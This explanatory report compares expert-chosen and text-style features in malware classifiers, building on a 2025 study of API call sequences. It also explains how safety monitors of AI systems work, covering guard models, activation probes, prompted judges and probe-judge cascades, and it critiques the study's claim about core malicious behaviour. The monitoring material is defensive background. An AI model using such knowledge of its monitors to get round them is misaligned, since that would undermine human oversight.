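# Expert-chosen and learned features in safety classifiers: does domain knowledge reduce reliance on shortcuts?

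## What are features, shortcuts and monitors?

A safety classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into harmful and harmless, or into several kinds of harm. Security companies use them to find malicious software (malware), and AI developers use them to catch dangerous requests to a language model and dangerous answers from it. Every classifier bases its decisions on measured properties of its input. Specialists can choose those properties using what they know about attacks, or a neural network can learn its own from raw data.

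Computer security researchers have not settled whether expert-chosen or learned features work better. *Demystifying Feature Engineering in Malware Analysis of API Call Sequences* (Qu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reported that malware classifiers did better with features people had selected than with features learned from text. One possible reason is that expert knowledge keeps a classifier from relying on shortcuts, which are cues that work in the training data but fail later. If so, this also matters for the classifiers that monitor AI systems, because most of these classifiers learn from text or from a model's internal activity.

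### Features and classifiers

A feature is a measured property of an input that a classifier uses to make a decision. For an email, it might be the number of links or whether the sender is in the recipient's address book. For chatbots, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) treats any number determined by a prompt and its reply as a feature.

The simplest classifiers multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results:

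score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The classifier flags an input if its score exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit a set of labelled examples, but a person chooses the threshold, as Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* points out. A neural network passes its input through many layers of weighted sums, and the early layers in effect compute new features for the later ones.

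Malware analysis illustrates the difference between expert-chosen and learned features. Analysts run a suspect program in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what the program does. This produces an API call sequence, an ordered record of the program's requests to the operating system and their parameters. An entry might contain the name of a system function, the name of a library file and two memory addresses. To make expert-chosen features (also called knowledge-based features), people sort the entries' contents into fields such as function names, file paths and addresses, and give each field its own encoding and place in the input. To make text-style features, they remove the punctuation and pass everything to the network as one long run of words. The network has to learn from context which words are function names and which are files.

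### Shortcuts and distribution shift

An intrusion detector watches network traffic for attacks. Suppose a large share of the attacks in its training data came from one region of the network. The detector can score well by learning that region's range of IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on a network, without learning what an attack looks like. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives this example, and Qu and colleagues repeat it. Such a detector will miss an attacker who connects from somewhere else and will raise alarms about innocent people in that region.

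The IP range is a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions of use. P(attack | cue) is well above the general rate of attacks in the training data, but not in the traffic the detector classifies later. Any difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is later used on is a distribution shift. A shortcut reduces accuracy only under such a shift, so the IP range works as long as the attackers keep using that range.

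Ordinary testing tends to miss shortcuts because researchers usually split one collection of data at random, train on one part and test on the other, so the misleading cue is present in both. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around. Shape, size and position had all fitted the training data equally well, so the network could not learn from that data which of them people intended it to use. The paper also describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on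 scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia rates differ between hospitals.

Arp and colleagues deliberately produced a shortcut in a malware detector. They combined 10,000 benign Android apps from Google's official store with 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app markets, and trained the detector on features from an existing system, Drebin. It detected 96.4% of the malware. When they repeated the experiment with malicious apps also taken from Google's store, the detection rate dropped to 84.6%. The web address play.google.com was one of the five features that most strongly marked an app as benign, which fits with the first detector having partly learned where apps came from.

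Whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends on the classifier's task. Arp and colleagues note that a correlation that is spurious in one setting can be a valid signal in another, and they advise researchers to state the objective beforehand. For example, an administrator who only wants to block one hostile network for a week can reasonably use its IP range.

### Monitors of AI systems

A monitor is a classifier that checks the inputs, outputs, actions or internal activity of an AI system for harm. Three designs are relevant to this report, and they differ in the data they classify.

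A guard model is a language model further trained on labelled examples to read the text of prompts or responses and mark it as safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard, for example, receives moderation instructions, a list of safety categories and the conversation (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). It returns a verdict and a category and, when judging a response, also reports whether that response was a refusal. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes guards with a fixed set of categories, such as Qwen3Guard, from policy-conditioned guards, which receive a written rule together with the case. If a company must delete personal data within ninety days, a guard with fixed categories is not given that rule.

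A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes text. The probe does not read the text itself. A basic linear probe takes the activations xⱼ at one layer for each of n tokens, multiplies them by a learned list of weights w, and averages:

f = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

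The language model stays frozen while the probe trains (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *False Sense of Security*). Probes add little computation because the monitored model has to compute its activations anyway. A probe can also produce a new score at every token, which lets a developer stop an answer before it is finished. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind now uses probes against cyber misuse in its Gemini models.

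A prompted language-model judge is a general-purpose model that is given written instructions and a text to assess, and returns a verdict. It needs no training for the task, and anyone can change its criteria by editing the instructions. However, Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of running the system. They therefore also tested a cascade, in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes only the doubtful ones to the judge. The cascade sent fewer than 10% of cases to the judge and missed fewer attacks than the judge did alone.

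### Naming, measuring and weighting

The term "hand-built" can refer to at least three steps in making a classifier: naming a feature, measuring it, and setting its weight. In a fully hand-built malware detector, an analyst decides that changes to a certain system setting are suspicious, writes code that looks for them, and assigns them a number of points. In recent systems, different parties usually handle these steps.

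Mu and colleagues at OpenAI built a system that scores a chatbot's replies during training. It is not a monitor, but it has the same parts. The researchers wrote short yes-or-no statements about a reply, for example that it contains judgmental language. A second language model, the grader, reads the reply and gives the probability that each statement is true. A linear formula combines these probabilities, with weights fitted to ranked examples. If the grader gives 0.9 for judgmental language and the fitted weight is −2 (both numbers are invented), the feature lowers the reply's score by 1.8. An expert chose the feature, a language model measured it, and its weight was fitted to data. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) divides the work in the same way.

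A well-named feature can still be measured badly. A feature extractor is the piece of code, person or prompted language model that assigns a value to a named feature. Mu and colleagues tested language-model graders of four sizes on the same statements and compared the results with their own labels. Average accuracy ran from 44% for the smallest grader to 94% for the largest, though even the 94% may be an overestimate, because they had used the same labelled examples to tune the graders' instructions. A poor grader could also bring a shortcut back in, for instance by finding an apology wherever the word "sorry" appears.

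Even when people choose a classifier's features, its weights can be learned from data. *SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) uses categories of harm that people drew up. A language model lists who might be harmed if a chatbot complied with a request, in what way, how badly and how probably, and a formula with 28 parameters turns the list into a harmfulness score. The researchers fitted the parameters to 500 labelled prompts, though they point out that an organisation could set them directly from its policy. The fitted version gave defamation the largest weight, ahead of harm to children. Few experts would have chosen that order, which shows how much a system with expert-chosen features can still depend on its training examples.

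In the malware study, people chose and encoded the fields, ordinary code filled them in, and a neural network weighted them. With a probe, nobody names the features in advance. Sparse autoencoders automatically find features as directions in a model's activations, and the descriptions are added afterwards, often by another model.

### Measures of performance

Studies in this field report several measures of performance, and which classifier looks best can depend on the measure. In an invented example, a classifier sorts 1,000 programs into benign software, trojans (malware disguised as something useful) and keyloggers (malware that records what a person types).

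| Actual class | Labelled benign | Labelled trojan | Labelled keylogger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (900) | 891 | 9 | 0 |
| Trojan (80) | 5 | 75 | 0 |
| Keylogger (20) | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is (891 + 75) / 1,000, or 96.6%. It is this high even though the classifier has never recognised a keylogger.

F1 is calculated for one class at a time and combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the programs given a label that deserve it, and recall is the share of the programs in a class that receive the right label. Their harmonic mean is F1:

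F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For trojans, precision is 75/104 and recall is 75/80, so F1 is 0.82. F1 is 0.99 for benign programs and zero for keyloggers. Macro-averaged F1 is the unweighted mean of the three, 0.60. Labelling all twenty keyloggers correctly would have raised accuracy by only two points, to 98.6%, but it would have raised macro-averaged F1 to 0.97.

Something similar happened in the malware study, where one text-style classifier reached 95.15% accuracy but an F1 of only 77.46% because it recognised almost no keyloggers. Macro-averaging exposes such a failure, but it also lets a few rare samples change the score substantially. According to *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014), it gives rare classes disproportionate weight. A second formula is also called macro F1, but it can score heavily biased classifiers too highly, so *Macro F1 and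 Macro F1* (2019) recommends the plain mean.

Monitors often only need to classify an input as harmful or not. In the table, 95 of the 100 malicious programs received some malware label, a true-positive rate of 95%. Nine of the 900 benign programs did too, a false-positive rate of 1%. These rates don't show the trouble with keyloggers. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so a fair comparison measures how much harm each monitor catches at the same false-positive rate. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) set their thresholds so that each monitor flagged at most 5% of a set of benign conversations. Their probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, and a language model reading the text caught 72.7%.

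Even a low false-positive rate can be too high when harmful inputs are rare. Arp and colleagues give an example with 100 benign inputs for every attack. A detector that catches 99% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 1% then raises about 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches.

AUC is the area under the curve that plots true-positive rate against false-positive rate across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 100 malicious and 900 benign programs in the table form 90,000 such pairs. If the malware labels came from a single score and threshold, each of the 95 flagged malicious programs must have scored higher than each of the 891 unflagged benign ones. At least 95 × 891 = 84,645 pairs are therefore ranked correctly, so AUC is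 at least 0.94.

AUC does not depend on the threshold, so a monitor can rank cases well and still classify them poorly at its built-in threshold. On one set of regulatory cases, Sadhu and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.908 for Qwen3Guard but an F1 of 0.158 at that threshold. When they reset the threshold using ten labelled pairs of examples, F1 rose to 0.804.

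## What did the study of malware classifiers compare, and what did it find?

Qu and colleagues trained the same three kinds of neural network on two versions of the same sandbox records, one made of expert-chosen features and one of plain text. They wanted to know which version led to better classification, which parts of the records mattered most, and whether the networks had learned to recognise malicious behaviour or something unrelated to it.

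Qu and colleagues review fifteen earlier malware classifiers, ten with expert-chosen features and five with text-style features. Because these systems also differed in their networks and in the parameters they used, their results do not show how much the features contributed. The review lists none that used memory addresses. For example, Zhang, Qi and Wang (2019), in *Dynamic Malware Analysis with Feature Engineering and Feature Learning*, left them out as relatively unimportant. Qu and colleagues included addresses because they were the most common type of data in the records they examined, almost as common as function names and integers combined.

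### A sample API call

The paper's example is a call to LdrGetProcedureAddress, a Windows function that finds where another function is in memory. Windows keeps many shared functions in library files called DLLs. According to Microsoft's *GetProcAddress function (libloaderapi.h)*, which describes a closely related function, a program supplies a DLL and the name or number of the function it wants, and receives that function's address. In the example, a program looks up CryptDeriveKey, a function for making encryption keys. The record contains five parameters:

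| Parameter | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ModuleName | ADVAPI32.dll | The DLL that contains the function |
| ModuleHandle | 0x76520000 | Where the DLL starts in memory |
| FunctionName | CryptDeriveKey | The function the program wants |
| Ordinal | 0 | The function's number (zero because the program asked by name) |
| FunctionAddress | 0x76563464 | Where the function is |

The two addresses are hexadecimal numbers, and the function's address is 275,556 bytes after the start of the DLL. Both addresses can change the next time the program runs, because Windows may load the DLL somewhere else. The function definition in NtDoc's *LdrGetProcedureAddress* has no parameter for the DLL's name, so the sandbox seems to have added it to the record.

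### The expert-chosen features

The expert pipeline encodes each type of data separately and joins the results into a list of 132 numbers per call.

| Type of data | In the sample call | Encoding | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function name | LdrGetProcedureAddress | Word2Vec | 32 |
| DLL names | ADVAPI32.dll | Similarity encoding | 16 |
| File paths, registry keys and URLs | None | Similarity encoding | 16 each |
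| Integers | Ordinal | Feature hashing | 16 |
| Addresses | ModuleHandle, FunctionAddress | Feature hashing | 20 |

Word2Vec learns a list of numbers for each word by training a model to predict the words near it, so words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar numbers. Qu and colleagues used the version described in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013). They treated each function name as a word and trained Word2Vec on the call sequences of all their samples. The expert pipeline therefore has a learned component too, because the data determined which functions had similar encodings, even though people decided to give function names their own field.

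For text parameters, the pipeline first uses hand-written search patterns to pick out file paths, DLL names, URLs and registry keys (entries in the database where Windows stores its settings). It then compares each string with the most frequent strings of the same type in the training data. Each comparison produces one number, so 16 numbers correspond to 16 reference strings. The comparison is based on the runs of three, four and five consecutive characters in each string:

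similarity = shared runs / √(runs in first string × runs in second string)

ADVAPI32.dll and KERNEL32.dll each contain 27 different runs. They share nine, all from the ending "32.dll", so their similarity is 9/27, or about 0.33. If KERNEL32.dll is one of the reference names, 0.33 becomes one of the 16 numbers for the sample call's DLL.

Cerda, Varoquaux and Kégl developed this approach in *Similarity encoding for learning with dirty categorical variables* (2018) for untidy tables, where one company might appear under several names. On seven datasets, it generally led to better predictions than giving every spelling an unrelated code. It can also encode strings that were not in the training data, but it measures how alike two names look, and two DLLs with similar names may do quite different things. Qu and colleagues describe no encoder for strings outside the four types, so CryptDeriveKey,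 the function the program was looking for, is apparently not represented in the 132 numbers.

### Feature hashing

A number's meaning depends on which parameter it belongs to. Zhang and colleagues point out that 22 could be a port (a numbered channel for network traffic) or a size. They adapted feature hashing to keep each parameter's name and number together, and Qu and colleagues used the same formula.

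Feature hashing assigns each parameter name to a bucket, which is one position in a fixed-length list. A hash function chooses the bucket. It converts text to a number in an arbitrary way, but always gives the same result for the same text. A second hash function gives each name a sign, +1 or −1. The value of bucket i is

φᵢ = Σⱼ sign(nameⱼ) × log(|valueⱼ| + 1)

where the sum covers every parameter j whose name belongs to bucket i. The logarithm compresses values that may range from zero to billions. For addresses, the choice of bucket also depends on the region of memory, such as the part for ordinary programs or the part for the core of the operating system.

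With natural logarithms, the two addresses in the sample call give

log(1,985,085,440 + 1) ≈ 21.4089

log(1,985,360,996 + 1) ≈ 21.4091

Suppose ModuleHandle belongs to bucket 3 with a plus sign and FunctionAddress to bucket 11 with a minus sign. The 20 numbers for addresses are then all zero except for 21.409 in bucket 3 and −21.409 in bucket 11. If Windows loaded the DLL at 0x75A10000 in another run, the number in bucket 3 would change only to 21.403, so the encoding removes most of the variation between runs. It still separates addresses that are very far apart, so 0x00400000, where many Windows programs start, becomes 15.249.

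The Ordinal parameter contributes log(0 + 1), which is zero. Its bucket would have the same value if the parameter were missing.

Two names are sometimes assigned to the same bucket. If this happened to ModuleHandle and FunctionAddress, the bucket would hold 42.818 if their signs matched, and their values would almost cancel out if the signs differed. In *Feature Hashing for Large Scale Multitask Learning* (2009), Weinberger, Dasgupta and colleagues introduced the random signs so that collisions would not systematically make two inputs look more alike than they are. Individual collisions still cause errors, but the errors average out to zero over the possible choices of hash function. The researchers used the method to give each of 433,167 email users a personal spam filter. Storing a weight for every pair of user and word would have taken about 16 trillion numbers. With a table of about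 four million, the personal filters let through 30% less spam than a single shared filter.

### The text-style features

For the text pipeline, Qu and colleagues removed brackets, colons, slashes and other special characters from the records, then split the remaining text wherever there was a space. Leaving out labels such as "name" and "value", the sample call becomes roughly this:

> ldrgetprocedureaddress modulename advapi32 dll modulehandle 0x76520000 functionname cryptderivekey ordinal 0 functionaddress 0x76563464

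The researchers kept the 70,000 most frequent words as a vocabulary and replaced all others with a single marker for unknown words. An embedding layer gives each word its own list of numbers, 96 for one of the networks and 64 for the other two. The network adjusts these numbers during training, so unlike the hashing formula's output, they have no fixed relation to the word's spelling or value.

The text pipeline treats 0x76520000 and 0x76563464 as different words, as unrelated at the start of training as "software" and "milliseconds". If the DLL moves to 0x75A10000 in the next run, that address becomes yet another word, or the unknown-word marker if it was rare in the training data. However, the text pipeline can use any frequent string, including function names such as CryptDeriveKey that the expert pipeline leaves out.

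Qu and colleagues also tried two other ways of splitting the text. Splitting at punctuation as well as spaces gave an F1 of 90.93% with a vocabulary of 70,000. Byte pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging frequent pairs of characters or word pieces, gave 91.04%. Splitting only at spaces gave 89.69%, but they chose it because whole words are easier to interpret in the later analysis. Its F1 had risen steadily as the vocabulary grew, from 87.41% with 30,000 words, and they did not test vocabularies above 70,000.

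### Data and training

The malware records came from a public collection that Bošanský, Kouba and colleagues (2022) describe in *Avast-CTU Public CAPE Dataset*. It contains reports on 48,976 malicious programs from ten families (groups of related programs), most of them collected between 2017 and 2019. The researchers ran each program in a sandbox called CAPEv2 on Windows 7 machines set up to resemble real personal computers, with Office, Chrome, Spotify, a saved password and an internet connection.

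Qu and colleagues used about 44,000 of these reports. Some of their sample counts for malware families differ considerably from those in the original paper. For example, they list 96 Lokibot samples, while Bošanský and colleagues list 4,191.

The public collection contains no harmless software, so Qu and colleagues downloaded programs from PortableApps, SourceForge and Softonic. They checked the programs with VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, and ran each one in CAPEv2 for five minutes, which produced 44,067 reports on benign programs. Because the collection had few keyloggers, they added more from VirusShare, a malware archive, bringing the number of keylogger reports to 2,234. They reported results for both the "raw" dataset, without these additions, and the "supplemented" dataset, with them.

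They split the data by date, training on samples from before May 2019 and testing on later ones. Bošanský and colleagues had shown that a random split can overstate how well a classifier handles newer samples. One of their classifiers used only static properties, which can be read from the program file without running it. It identified the right malware family in over 95% of cases with a random split, but in only about 63% when the test samples were newer than the training samples. A second classifier that also used records of behaviour reached 94.5% on the newer samples.

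Qu and colleagues randomly discarded samples from the larger families within each month to keep each family's proportion constant over time. They also kept four benign programs for every malicious one. Two families, Adload and Lokibot, appeared only in the test set, as examples of new malware. They used separate validation data to choose each network's settings.

The three networks process a sequence differently. A convolutional neural network (CNN) applies the same small filters along the whole sequence. In this study, each filter covered two to five neighbouring entries, so it could detect short patterns of calls. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) goes through the entries in order and updates an internal memory at each step. A Transformer uses attention weights to combine information from all positions at once. In each network, a few further layers turned the result into one of seven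 labels: benign, banking malware, coin miner, keylogger, password stealer, remote access trojan or other trojan. A coin miner uses the victim's computer to produce cryptocurrency, and a remote access trojan lets an attacker control the computer from elsewhere.

### Classification results

All three networks did better with expert-chosen features, on both datasets and on every measure in the paper. The table gives accuracy and macro-averaged F1 as percentages.

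| Features | Network | Accuracy, raw | F1, raw | Accuracy, supplemented | F1, supplemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-chosen | CNN | 99.04 | 99.02 | 99.13 | 99.13 |
| Expert-chosen | LSTM | 98.67 | 98.65 | 98.61 | 98.15 |
| Expert-chosen | Transformer | 97.00 | 96.93 | 97.77 | 96.96 |
| Text-style | CNN | 95.15 | 77.46 | 94.80 | 89.69 |
| Text-style | LSTM | 94.09 | 76.15 | 93.13 | 87.39 |
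| Text-style | Transformer | 93.77 | 75.45 | 92.46 | 85.76 |

On the raw data, the difference in F1 was 21 to 23 points for every network, while the difference in accuracy was only three to five points. Much of the gap between the two measures comes from the keyloggers that the CNN missed with text-style features, because an F1 of zero in one of seven classes lowers the macro average by about 14 points. With expert-chosen features, the CNN recognised keyloggers well despite having few examples of them. Qu and colleagues conclude that expert features are especially useful when a class has little training data.

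Adding keyloggers reduced the F1 difference to between 9 and 11 points. The text-style CNN gained 12 points, mostly because it recognised many more keyloggers, while the expert-feature CNN had almost no room to improve. The difference in accuracy, however, grew slightly for all three networks because each text-style classifier became a little less accurate overall.

When the networks misclassified keyloggers, they tended to label them as remote access trojans. The paper attributes this to shared behaviour, since remote access trojans usually record keystrokes too. The text-style Transformer recognised some keyloggers in the raw data that the text-style CNN missed, but it benefited less from the additional samples.

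The CNN had the highest F1 of the networks with each kind of feature. Qu and colleagues suggest that short, local patterns of calls carry much of the information about a program, which would favour the CNN because it is built to detect such patterns. The choice of network mattered much less than the choice of features. Even the weakest network with expert-chosen features had a higher F1 than the strongest with text-style features.

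### Removing some of the inputs

Qu and colleagues ran an ablation study, which removes parts of a system to find out what they contribute. They trained classifiers on six combinations of inputs from the supplemented dataset: function names alone, parameters alone, function names with one type of parameter (strings, integers or addresses), and all inputs together. They then compared the classifiers' curves of true-positive rate against false-positive rate, averaged over the classes.

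With the expert pipeline, using all the features together worked best and using parameters alone worked worst. The paper concludes that adding any type of parameter improves on function names alone, but it also describes the result with strings as similar to that with names alone.

With the text pipeline, function names alone worked best. Adding any type of parameter made the classifier perform worse, and adding strings reduced performance the most. This is surprising because parameters can distinguish harmless calls from malicious ones that otherwise look the same. In Zhang and colleagues' example, writing to a file may be harmless if the program created the file but malicious if the file belongs to the operating system.

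Qu and colleagues offer a possible explanation. When the text contains many string parameters, the network may confuse them with function names, which could disrupt the patterns in the sequence of calls. The expert pipeline prevents this confusion by putting the two types in separate positions. If the explanation is right, part of the benefit of expert features comes from how people organised the data, not from what they chose to include. The researchers did not test this directly, for instance by labelling each word with its type.

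### Which features the classifiers used

Qu and colleagues used a different method for each pipeline to find out what the classifiers had learned. They calculated Pearson correlations for the expert features. These measure how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship, on a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means no such relationship.

| Class | Addresses | Strings | Function names | Integers |
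|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | −0.483 | −0.726 | 0.295 | 0.373 |
| Banking malware | 0.143 | 0.249 | −0.202 | −0.341 |
| Coin miner | −0.582 | −0.042 | −0.390 | 0.018 |
| Keylogger | 0.015 | 0.192 | 0.213 | −0.009 |
| Password stealer | −0.422 | 0.631 | 0.060 | 0.096 |
| Remote access trojan | 0.482 | 0.188 | 0.349 | −0.053 |
| Other trojan | 0.339 | 0.417 | 0.136 | −0.057 |
| All | 0.512 | 0.396 | 0.400 | −0.091 |

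Strings had the strongest correlations with single classes, −0.726 for benign programs and 0.631 for password stealers. Across all classes, addresses had the highest correlation, 0.512, which surprised Qu and colleagues because people can rarely interpret an address. They do not explain how they reduced each group of features, such as the 64 numbers for strings, to the single number needed to compute a correlation.

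For the text pipeline, they used SHAP values, which divide the credit for one prediction among the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted the idea from game theory, where Shapley values divide a payoff among cooperating players. The method adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the model's expected output, and averages the changes over every possible order.

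Suppose a classifier gives a program a 10% chance of being a trojan before it has any information about the words "ntdelayexecution" and "milliseconds". The estimate is 40% with "ntdelayexecution" alone, 30% with "milliseconds" alone and 50% with both. If "ntdelayexecution" is added first, it raises the estimate by 30 percentage points and "milliseconds" raises it by another 10. In the opposite order, each adds 20. The SHAP values are the averages over the two orders, 25 points for "ntdelayexecution" and 15 for "milliseconds", which add up to the whole rise from 10% to 50%. The number of possible orders grows so quickly with the number of features that researchers usually estimate SHAP values instead of calculating them exactly.

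Qu and colleagues summed each word's absolute SHAP values, so a word could rank highly for a class whether it made that label more or less likely. The ten highest-ranked words for benign programs mostly concerned the registry and files, and included "hkey", "regopenkeyexw", "software" and "microsoft". The lists for all six types of malware contained "modulehandle", "functionaddress" and "dll", which all occur in the sample call. Four of the six also contained "ldrgetprocedureaddress" itself. Words related to time, such as "milliseconds" and "ntdelayexecution", ranked highly for several types, especially remote access trojans. According to the paper, malware often waits before acting to avoid detection.

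Qu and colleagues were concerned that the classifiers depended on handles (references to system resources, such as the start address of a DLL) and other addresses. These values change from one run to the next, so they are poor evidence of what a program is, and the researchers argue that they need manual treatment such as feature hashing. However, most of the relevant words in the lists are the names of such parameters, not the changing values.

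### The attention example

The last comparison used attention weights from the Transformers. As *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) explains, a Transformer computes a score for how well each position in a sequence matches the position it is currently processing. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network then uses these weights to mix information from the different positions:

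Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q and K contain the lists of numbers that the network compares to get the scores, V contains the information it mixes, and dₖ is the length of each list in K. A position with a large weight contributed a lot to the mixture at that step. Qu and colleagues treated the weights as a sign of which parts of the record were important to the classifier.

Qu and colleagues examined one program that the classifier had labelled as a trojan. With expert-chosen features, attention was highest in two groups of calls, at positions 9 to 13 and 92 to 98. One call looked up the registry setting DisableUserModeCallbackFilter, which they link to attempts to detect debugging tools or virtual machines. Others, including LdrGetProcedureAddress, loaded DLLs and found functions inside them. They write that such calls may be part of installing system hooks, which let a program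 intercept what a user does.

With text-style features, the most prominent words were GetSystemTimeAsFileTime, which returns the current time, NtDelayExecution, which makes a program wait, and "keyhandle", which relates to the registry. Qu and colleagues interpret these mainly as signs of anti-debugging behaviour. For example, a malicious program may delay harmful actions until the sandbox is likely to have stopped recording. Many kinds of malware do this, so they do not regard it as a core characteristic of trojans. Both Transformers gave weight to GetSystemTimeAsFileTime.

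They conclude from this comparison that models with text-style features "tend to focus more on superficial features, such as anti-debugging behaviors". They describe models with expert-chosen features as "more effective at capturing the core characteristics of samples", such as the installation of system hooks.

The researchers recommend that developers reconsider features that analysts overlook because they are hard to interpret, such as addresses, and organise the inputs carefully when adding new ones. They warn that the results may not carry over to other datasets, and that their data do not account for malware that hides its behaviour when it detects a sandbox.

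## Does that study show that expert features capture the core of malicious behaviour?

Qu and colleagues claim that classifiers score better with expert-chosen features, and that these features direct a classifier to core malicious behaviour while text-style features direct it to superficial signs. The scores support the first claim, though they leave doubts about the size and cause of the advantage. They cannot support the second, because a classifier that relies on a shortcut also scores well as long as the shortcut keeps working.

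### The size of the advantage

On the raw data, most of the F1 gap between the two CNNs comes from the keyloggers that the CNN with text-style features missed. If that CNN's F1 for keyloggers was zero, its average over the other six classes was 77.46 × 7 / 6, or about 90.4%. The expert-feature CNN averaged at least 98.8% on those six, so the gap without keyloggers is about nine points, close to the 9.4 points that remained after the researchers added more keyloggers.

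The published figures also raise a question about averaging. Qu and colleagues state that they macro-averaged their measures, so recall should be the plain mean over the seven classes. Because four fifths of the programs are benign, that mean can easily differ from accuracy. With text-style features, the two differ by 5 to 19 points. With expert-chosen features, they are within 0.01 points of each other in five of the six results. Recall weighted by class size always equals accuracy:

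Σ (class size / total) × (correct in class / class size) = total correct / total

If the researchers weighted only the expert results by class size, the F1 gap is overstated. But the match may have another explanation, since a classifier that does about equally well on every class has similar values for both.

The expert features also do better on accuracy, which avoids this problem. On the supplemented data, the CNN mislabelled 0.87% of programs with expert-chosen features and 5.20% with text-style features. The researchers tuned each network separately for each kind of feature, which makes the comparison fair. They report only the best result for each network, without the spread over repeated training runs, but the expert features did clearly better in all three networks.

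How the text is split explains little of the gap. Qu and colleagues chose words over byte pair encoding because words are more readable. Byte pair encoding would have narrowed the CNN's gap on the supplemented data only from 9.4 to 8.1 points, and the CNN's accuracy was slightly lower with it, at 94.44% against 94.80%.

Input length could matter much more. The researchers limited each sequence to 1,024 entries. In the expert pipeline, an entry is an API call, but they do not say whether an entry in the text pipeline is a call or a word. Their example call, LdrGetProcedureAddress, becomes about 12 words, so 1,024 words would cover only about 85 calls of that length. Even coin miners, which they singled out for their short records, averaged 311 calls. If the limit applied to words, the text classifiers probably saw much less of each program.

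The unit seems more likely to be words than calls, at least for the Transformer. At 12 words per call, 1,024 calls would be about 12,000 words. A Transformer compares every position with every other, so that length would require 144 times as many attention scores as 1,024 words.

If the limit is counted in words, it could also explain why adding parameters, especially strings, made the text classifiers worse. Qu and colleagues suspect that the network confused strings with function names, but parameters would also take up space that later calls could have used. Strings would take up the most, because a file path becomes several words once the slashes are removed. The researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by giving both pipelines the same calls.

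In the main comparison, the text classifiers also receive all the parameters, even though they did better without them. To compare each pipeline at its best, the researchers would have to test the full expert input against text containing only function names. They present the ablation results only as curves, which readers cannot compare directly with the F1 scores in the main results.

We can learn little about choosing features from the advantage, whatever its size, because Qu and colleagues set out to encode all the data in the calls to avoid missing anything useful. Their expert rules concern the format of the records. They distinguish a registry key from a URL, or a port from a size, but none describes an attack. The experiment therefore mainly compares two ways of organising similar information.

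A network can also use the structure of a record without a hand-made encoding for each field. Bošanský and colleagues used hierarchical multi-instance learning, which follows the nested layout of a sandbox report instead of flattening it into text. People chose which two sections of the report to include, and software converted their contents automatically. This classifier reached 94.5% accuracy on newer samples, but it distinguished ten malware families from each other, without any benign software, so the score is not comparable with those of Qu and colleagues. Training this kind of classifier on Qu and colleagues' data would help to show how much of the advantage comes from structure alone.

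### The evidence about core behaviour

The claim about core behaviour depends mainly on the attention example, the only analysis that applies the same method to both kinds of features. The example covers one trojan, and Qu and colleagues do not explain why they picked it. It also covers only the Transformer, which had the lowest F1 of the three networks. For the text version, the published weights come from the first of the network's two attention layers.

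The calls the expert model highlights are weak evidence of system hooks, because ordinary programs also load libraries and look up functions in them. Windows programs usually install hooks with SetWindowsHookEx, which the paper's discussion of the trojan does not mention.

The text classifiers used some of the same cues as the expert model. DisableUserModeCallbackFilter, the registry setting that appears in the expert model's highlighted calls, ranks first in the SHAP lists for trojans, remote access trojans and password stealers, and second for coin miners. Qu and colleagues treat looking up functions as a sign of core behaviour in the expert model, but describe related words in the text model's lists, such as "functionaddress", as unstable and hard to interpret.

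They also link the registry query to detecting debuggers or virtual machines, the sort of behaviour they call superficial in the text model. But the query may not be meant to detect either. Microsoft's support article *Exceptions that are thrown from an application that runs in a 64-bit...* describes the setting as part of a fix for Windows Vista, Windows 7 and two server versions. On 64-bit systems, Windows could ignore an error in a callback, a program routine that the operating system calls. The program then carried on in an inconsistent state and crashed later. Changing the setting made Windows deal with the error when it happened. The article mentions neither debugger detection nor virtual machines.

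Windows may have made the query itself. The setting belongs to a part of the registry that Windows checks whenever a program starts, according to Microsoft's 2004 blog post *image file execution options*. In the post, a trace of a "hello world" program showed Windows looking up nine values there. DisableUserModeCallbackFilter is not among them, but the post is five years older than the repair. The first group of highlighted calls was at positions 9 to 13, near the start of the record, where start-up activity would be. A trace of a harmless program on the same version of Windows could show whether Windows makes this query itself.

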